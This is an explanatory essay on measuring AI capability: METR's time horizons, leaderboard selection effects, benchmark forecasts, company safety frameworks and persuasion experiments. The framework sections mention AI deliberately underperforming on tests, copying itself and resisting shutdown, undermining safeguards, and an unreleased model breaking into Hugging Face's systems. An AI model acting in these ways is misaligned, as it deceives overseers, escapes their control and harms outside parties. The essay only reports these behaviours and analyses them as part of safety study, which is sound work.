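METR has also tried measuring AI capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human starts to get more improvement for the money than an AI does. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had been competing to do since 2024. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5, which can complete software tasks that take people about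 three hours, made no real progress. The volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so few easy gains were left. Still, someone who saw only the dollar figures would think GPT-5 much less capable than someone who saw only the hours would.

### METR's time horizon

Most people who have seen a chart of AI progress have probably seen the one that measures it in hours, made by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit with about 30 staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls the chart a "discourse-dominating obsession" among researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores.

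Kwa and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI models on the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at what takes people minutes and fail at what takes them days, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve (a logistic curve) to each model's results. One way to write it is

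*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In April 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the longest 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. A model with both values would have *k* = 2/3, and the same curve would give it a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds, so the chosen success rate matters a lot. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The 50% horizon is useful to a programmer who can check the work and try again, but someone who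 wants to leave the model unsupervised needs a much higher success rate.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people evidently misses much of what makes it hard for a model.

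The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained with clear instructions. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the original paper's list of ways they differ from real work: a program can score them, they involve no other people or AI agents, they seldom require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few of them penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do all jobs. The people it timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often be quicker. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons there had different lengths, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several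 orders of magnitude.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and it failed too few tasks for METR to tell where its ability ended.

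On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks.

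Other scores also provide rougher estimates for newer models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam converts Epoch AI's general index of capability into METR's units. His comparisons imply an 80% horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. He also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Using Anthropic's own index, Todd estimates that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

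### Which results get published

Once a model is public, METR publishes every estimate it considers reliable, but it doesn't have the staff to measure every model. In May it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon.

Companies have more control over tests of their unreleased work. METR based its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic on 11 weeks that four researchers spent there. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary and useful to competitors. Outsiders saw the conclusion without most of the data behind it, which is a reason to be less sure of the estimate, but not to think it is too high or too low.

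A company can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, let a few favoured companies do this privately. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also tested their own private versions on the site and found that a company could gain even when its versions were identical or nearly identical.

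Identical versions can gain because every score is partly luck. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions, and that luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the truth. A single version has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 15 points too high. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 50%

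The best score among the ten versions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 15 points too high. The excess is about 6 points with two versions and about 25 with a hundred. This can happen without tampering, and every published score is genuine.

If some versions really are better, part of the gain is real. Suppose true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer of ten will then be about 22 points above the average version. About half of that gap is luck, so its score is about 11 points too high. The company could remove this excess by retesting the chosen version and publishing the second score, or it could say how many versions it tried.

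A critic who runs a model ten times and publishes the worst result makes the same error in the other direction. With the same random variation between runs, the worst of ten scores is about 15 points too low, so a company and a critic could publish real scores for the same model that are 31 points apart. Screenshots have much the same problem. A critic who tries ten times has a 65% chance of catching at least one failure from a model that fails one time in ten, and a developer who tries ten times has the same chance of getting at least one success from a model that succeeds one time in ten. In both cases, the reader needs to know how many attempts there were.

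Selection can happen without anyone intending it. ForecastBench compares AI systems' predictions with a score that superforecasters set in 2024, and new systems enter every two weeks. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The point is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and benefits if they stay ahead.

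### Making one number out of many

Even a fairly chosen set of results is too long for a headline, so someone has to combine them into a single score. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separated the scores by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable's 167. A headline saying that Astra leads would therefore mislead programmers, although it would be fair to mathematicians.

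METR's time-horizon estimates depend on which tasks it uses. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its analysis had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. At least one bias in METR's method works against AI. The method ignores people who tried a task and failed, which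 makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

A steady doubling still doesn't mean that ability is growing in equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure has units of equal size, so none can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". A rise of only two points in a score, for example, isn't enough to show that AI has hit a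 wall.

Summaries of test results usually keep the number and drop the caveats. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised METR's original paper for describing its limits, but complained that METR's blog and tweets had left them out. Good Judgment makes a similar complaint about the LEAP expert panel. The full report on one wave said that many forecasters doubted what an AI win on ForecastBench would mean, and that the design might overstate AI's skill. The blog post kept the dates and said only that the significance was "debated".

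### Forecasting the scores

Forecasters also like to predict test scores, because everyone can agree on who was right. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's results, and Epoch AI reviewed the answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. OpenAI announced its o3 model as the survey was getting under way, so the table also gives the scores with o3.

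| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 with o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

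The forecasts were mostly good. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had tried to predict reporting as well as capability and wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had tested them.

LEAP's experts were less accurate in their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's earlier work also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three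 other benchmarks.

The institute's panellists did forecast too low, but only by about three problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set held 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the odds that at least one model does so are higher when several try. The institute would also let the 33% stand even if later problem sets brought lower scores. The panellists were therefore forecasting the best of many attempts, and anyone who predicted a typical result was bound to come in low.

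In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out on May 8, before the survey closed. It passed the public's forecast and came within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. Asked when a model would reach eight hours at 80%, experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. If Naam's conversion is about right, OpenAI's models reached eight hours in 2026.

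### From scores to work

Respondents to the AI Digest survey had been nearly right about the scores, but their forecasts of AI's wider effects were much less accurate. They underestimated what customers would pay for AI. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

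Companies' own records can be compared more closely with test results, since both concern tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed, without help, 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

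Naam calculates from data like these that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. The horizon he derives from benchmark scores is 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people new to a task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If that difference accounts for a factor of ten, the messiness of real work has to account for only a further factor of about three at OpenAI. The benchmark still overstates what OpenAI can hand to an agent today.

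Naam's other claim, that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark, is weaker. He bases it on the 80% horizon from June to October. On tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On a curve as steep as the one in the earlier example, that would mean the 50% horizon grew about fivefold in seven months. If METR's horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America says, they would have grown about 3.4-fold in the same period. The agents may have improved quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

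METR has also started to score less clearly defined work. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers mark them. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the first makes a better headline. Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its own index, on tasks from its office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

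A model that performs worse than an employee can still make employees faster. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave people eight hours to speed up a training program with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task that could be scored with a clock.

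## How official lists decide which dangers are tracked

In documents usually called safety frameworks, AI companies have committed to act on a few test scores. A company names some dangers, describes how capable a model must be before each becomes serious, and promises to test for that level and add safeguards when a model reaches it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had agreed to publish such a framework and twelve had done so by December 2025.

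Lawmakers have since borrowed from these documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. As a result, companies can be legally required to assess a danger that a competitor chose to name.

### From many dangers to a few

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company chooses which dangers to track. Staff start with a wide range of risks, drawn from internal lists, their own experts and outside research, and pick the areas where future models seem most likely to lead to severe harm. For each area, they work out the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then identify the smallest set of capabilities it would need, which becomes a "critical capability level". They then write tests that trigger an alert somewhat before a model reaches that level, since it might otherwise pass the level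 between two rounds of testing.

Google doesn't explain why other areas dropped out along the way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more forthcoming. It gives five criteria, and a danger has to meet all of them before OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category":

- Plausible: someone can describe a chain of causes leading from advanced AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
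- Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

A danger can fail these criteria without being small or unlikely. Nuclear weapons could cause some of the most severe harms, yet in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a second list, of "Research Categories". It pointed to physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, and said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The same list includes a model's ability to underperform on tests deliberately, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI wants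 more research on these before it treats them like the tracked dangers. The main list therefore partly reflects which dangers have a workable test, so it is not a ranking of what OpenAI fears most.

How easily a danger can be measured also limits what companies do about it once they have named it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI that could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only whether its models could automate AI research, partly because this is easier to assess than the other fields.

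Whether a danger counts as new depends on what a company compares it with. OpenAI compares it with what was possible using the tools of 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses a world with the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these are sensible because a company that compared each model only with the one before it might find every step small and never identify a new danger. But when OpenAI and Google choose safeguards, they can also consider which models have already been released. Google may judge a release acceptable partly because an equally capable model is already public. OpenAI may relax its protections if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

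### The lists in force

The company frameworks have two public counterparts, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories with sufficiently advanced models must assess four "systemic risks" named in the Code and look for others themselves. The Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts and does not require anyone to run tests.

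| Document | Version in force | Dangers named | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Removed in this version |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No threshold |
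| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | "Exploratory" threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | One of four compulsory risks |
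| International AI Safety Report | Second edition, February 2026 | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; unreliability; loss of control; effects on jobs; risks to human autonomy | Reviewed, with no duty to test |

All five include biological and chemical weapons, as well as AI that escapes human control or speeds up its own development. Surprisingly, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It still tests its models' hacking skills at length and restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, so a company can give a danger considerable attention without putting it on its main list. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, meaning threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It handles other concerns through its usage policy and separate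 research.

Even a short list needs interpreting. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is easier to reach. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it means the first, and that it rewrote the threshold in April to say so. The distinction matters because METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, which is close to double.

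### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked danger, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and stopped many research jobs involving Astra or hacking until they could meet a stricter security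 standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, its first at the Critical level, in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

OpenAI announced in August that it was also rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. It has good reasons to, because its models are reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when it wrote them. But the company that has to follow the list also controls it. OpenAI's executives appoint the advisory group that reviews the categories, and they can reject the group's advice, although the board can reverse the executives' decisions.

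### How persuasion left one list and joined others

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The company said persuasion didn't fit its criteria and referred to its definition of severe harm, but didn't go through the criteria one by one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content came from. It said it would continue to forbid the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations.

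Persuasion easily meets the criterion of measurability, since researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. It is harder to link changed opinions to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone would have to persuade a great many people, those people would have to act, and others would have time to respond. But in the same revision, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category, although faster research also does damage only indirectly, through what it produces. OpenAI reasoned that a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and impossible to remedy. It presumably considers persuasion easier to undo.

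The EU published its code three months later and put harmful manipulation on the compulsory list. The difference comes from the law behind the code. As well as effects on health and safety, the AI Act counts serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole as systemic risks if they can spread widely. A campaign that misled voters across a continent could therefore qualify even if it caused no deaths.

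Google added harmful manipulation to its list of tracked dangers on September 22, 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The addition covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said that Google had built new tests for this, some with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study the following March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without those instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, along with behaviour. This design lets researchers measure how well a model manipulates people separately from how readily it tries.

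Google agrees that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, these are reasons to leave a danger off the list, but Google uses them to argue against very expensive measures to protect the model from theft. In the current version, Google recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

In May 2026, manipulation reappeared in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and explains how the company complies with California's AI law and the EU code. This document uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But OpenAI has written three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to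 manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The name of the danger also changed from "persuasion", which covers any success in changing minds, including by good arguments, to "harmful manipulation", which excludes honest persuasion. The narrower category is easier to defend as a danger but harder to test, because a researcher has to decide which changes of mind count as harmful manipulation.

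### Two experiments on persuasion

Neither of the main experiments on this question existed when OpenAI made its decision in 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. These results are relevant to OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which covers cost and scale as well as skill. A campaign has to recruit and pay every canvasser, while a model can hold many conversations at once.

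Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to the chatbot with a hidden agenda that people fear. In their experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), a chatbot quietly argued against each user's position on an economic policy when the subject arose. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

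The two results are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when someone sits down to hear its case but have little effect through occasional remarks. A one-point shift could decide a close referendum if it reached every voter and turned entirely into votes, but that is a lot to assume from a change of opinion on one policy. An open conversation has a far larger effect, but people know they are in one and can leave.

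By OpenAI's own standard, the decision to drop persuasion is still defensible. Neither experiment found anything close to severe harm as the company defines it, and the covert version, which would be hardest for society to notice and respond to, was weak. But the experiments weaken the idea that tests before release have little to offer, because they distinguished a 1-point effect from a 21-point one, a difference a company would surely want to know about before giving a model to hundreds of millions of people. The two conditions would also get different results under Google's definition, since 21 points is a substantial change in belief and 1 point isn't.

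### Slow harms and short lists

One objection to these frameworks is that they favour dramatic misuse over gradual or diffuse harm. OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes damage that builds slowly and can be repaired. The figure of $1 billion from a single incident has a similar effect. If a chatbot talked ten million people into wasting $100 each, they would lose $1 billion, but not in a single incident. The International AI Safety Report covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves, but none of the three companies has a threshold for either.

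The objection is right about slow harm but less so about misuse. All three companies track AI's ability to automate AI research, which can become dangerous without a criminal or terrorist. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI even covers sabotage that only raises the odds of a catastrophe much later. The lists mostly leave out harm that society could reverse, or that nobody could trace to one model.

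Defenders of a short list usually argue that it makes testing enforceable. A company can run a hacking test on every new model, compare the result with a threshold written in advance, and stop work if the model exceeds it, as OpenAI did with Astra. No test before release could show how many jobs a model will eliminate, because that depends on what thousands of employers do with it and with competing models. This is a good reason to leave such harms to governments and labour statistics, as long as nobody assumes the harms are minor because a safety framework omits them.

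Keeping the list short is a weaker reason for leaving out manipulation, which researchers can test with a few thousand volunteers. Google and the EU have each added it without making their lists unmanageable. A short list also doesn't ensure that companies keep their commitments. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone. It argued that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

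## How limitations are chosen and how long the claims last

Companies test their models for the dangers on their own lists, but nobody has to keep a list of what AI can't do. A limitation becomes known when someone notices it and others repeat it, and the best-known limitations are often not the most important ones.

In 2024 the most famous failure of chatbots was miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which many said had two. The mistake fitted into a screenshot, was obvious to anyone who could spell, and could be reproduced in seconds. It was also easy to explain, because language models take in text as chunks called tokens ("str", "aw" and "berry", for example) and have to recall how a chunk is spelled before they can count its letters. Few people had needed a chatbot to count letters, and models that write out their reasoning before answering mostly get it right.

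Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in its November model. These failures matter far more to a scientist who relies on the model, but only an expert is likely to spot them, they cannot be shown in a screenshot, and no simple theory explains them.

People also infer too much from a failure at an easy task. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was easier to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. AI has since done serious mathematics, although in 2024 it seemed reasonable to argue that a machine that couldn't count letters never would. Inferring competence at easy tasks from success at hard ones is just as unreliable. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models can solve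 the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Three meanings of "can't"

"AI can't do this" may mean that one model failed when somebody tried it, that models of this kind fail reliably, or that they can never succeed. These three claims need different evidence.

One transcript is enough to show that a model failed, and a later success doesn't make the report false. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* added that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Both were fair accounts of that week. When Claude helped to prove the hypothesis just over three months later, it contradicted only people who had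 taken the reports to mean that Claude couldn't do it.

To show that models fail reliably, a researcher has to test several of them many times and vary the wording of the task. Even 30 failures in 30 attempts are consistent with a success rate of almost 10%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to the models tested.

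Showing that a type of model can never do a task requires a reason that holds however much the model is trained. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal describe one for the transformer, the design behind most language models, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is right, it therefore can't solve certain problems in which each step depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can solve these problems if it can write out enough steps. The limit applies to only one way of using the model, so anyone who says what language models can't do should specify whether the model may write notes, run programs or check its work.

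### What experts expect to remain in 2030

The expert panel LEAP has tried to forecast which limitations will last. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts predicted what share of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each one was a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

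| Limitation | Median forecast | Middle half of experts | Why some expect it to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% | Models "don't know what they don't know" and can't guide their own learning |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% | Gathering training data requires many robots in real settings |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% | Failure on unfamiliar tasks may come from the architecture |
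| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% | Invented facts still do harm in medicine and law |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% | Informal reasoning about a messy world may need new architectures |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% | Systems serve different interests and lack common standards |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% | Working continuously for years, as an expert does, remains unsolved |

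As with LEAP's scenario question, these are predicted shares of votes and not probabilities.

The experts who gave low figures mostly expected more computing power, data and engineering to be enough to overcome the limitations. They thought models that look things up and check their answers would hallucinate less, and one described a Waymo taxi as "a robot on wheels" that already handles the physical world. Those who gave high figures often saw the limitations as connected and thought none would fully go away without a new kind of system. Among the 1,022 members of the public, the medians were between 25% and 35% for all seven items, so these respondents either saw little difference between the limitations or had no firm view about any of them.

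The lowest and highest figures in the table are for closely related limitations. The median forecast is that only 20% of the panel will consider long-term memory a serious limitation, compared with 55% for metacognition and continual learning. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from experience after its developer has finished training it, which is hard to imagine without long-term memory. The respondents' distinction is reasonable, since a system could store every conversation and still not get better at its job. But a journalist could use the same survey to report either that experts expect AI's memory problem to fade or that they expect its learning problem to remain.

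### A definition that produces a list of gaps

Asking experts what comes to mind will miss anything they have forgotten. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to be more systematic. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human intelligence testing and which divides cognition into broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing. They adapted the human tests for machines in ten domains worth 10 points each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

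GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4 points out of 10 in visual processing and none in storing long-term memories.

Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, and Laura Hiscott used these results in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) to argue that few obstacles remain. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, including the large one in visual processing, but think continual learning may need a breakthrough. Continual learning (scored as memory storage) and vision account for only 16 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost. It also lost 7 points for speed, 6 for working memory and 6 for retrieving what it knows. Singling out continual learning and vision therefore depends on a judgment about which gaps are hard to close, although better vision would also help with the working memory tests that use images.

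A single total can also hide a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new from one session to the next can really count as generally intelligent, however many points it collects elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different average. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten scores, the generalised mean is

*M*(*p*) = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

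With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the lowest scores count for more, and as *p* approaches zero, the result becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A system with 90% in nine domains and 0% in memory would score 81% on the ordinary average and 0% on the geometric mean. Combining the results across a range of values for *p* gives GPT-5 24% instead of 57%. The lower figure reflects the view that strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another, which is true of only some jobs.

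The definition also doesn't state whether a system must act on its own or only perform well on request, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of ways to define AGI, points out. And because the standard is a well-educated adult, the test gives no credit for exceeding that level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject.

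### Stochastic parrots

One of the most successful names for a limitation, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper concerns other things, such as the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training text, but people remember the parrot. Critics of AI have used the term since then to suggest that language models can only repeat.

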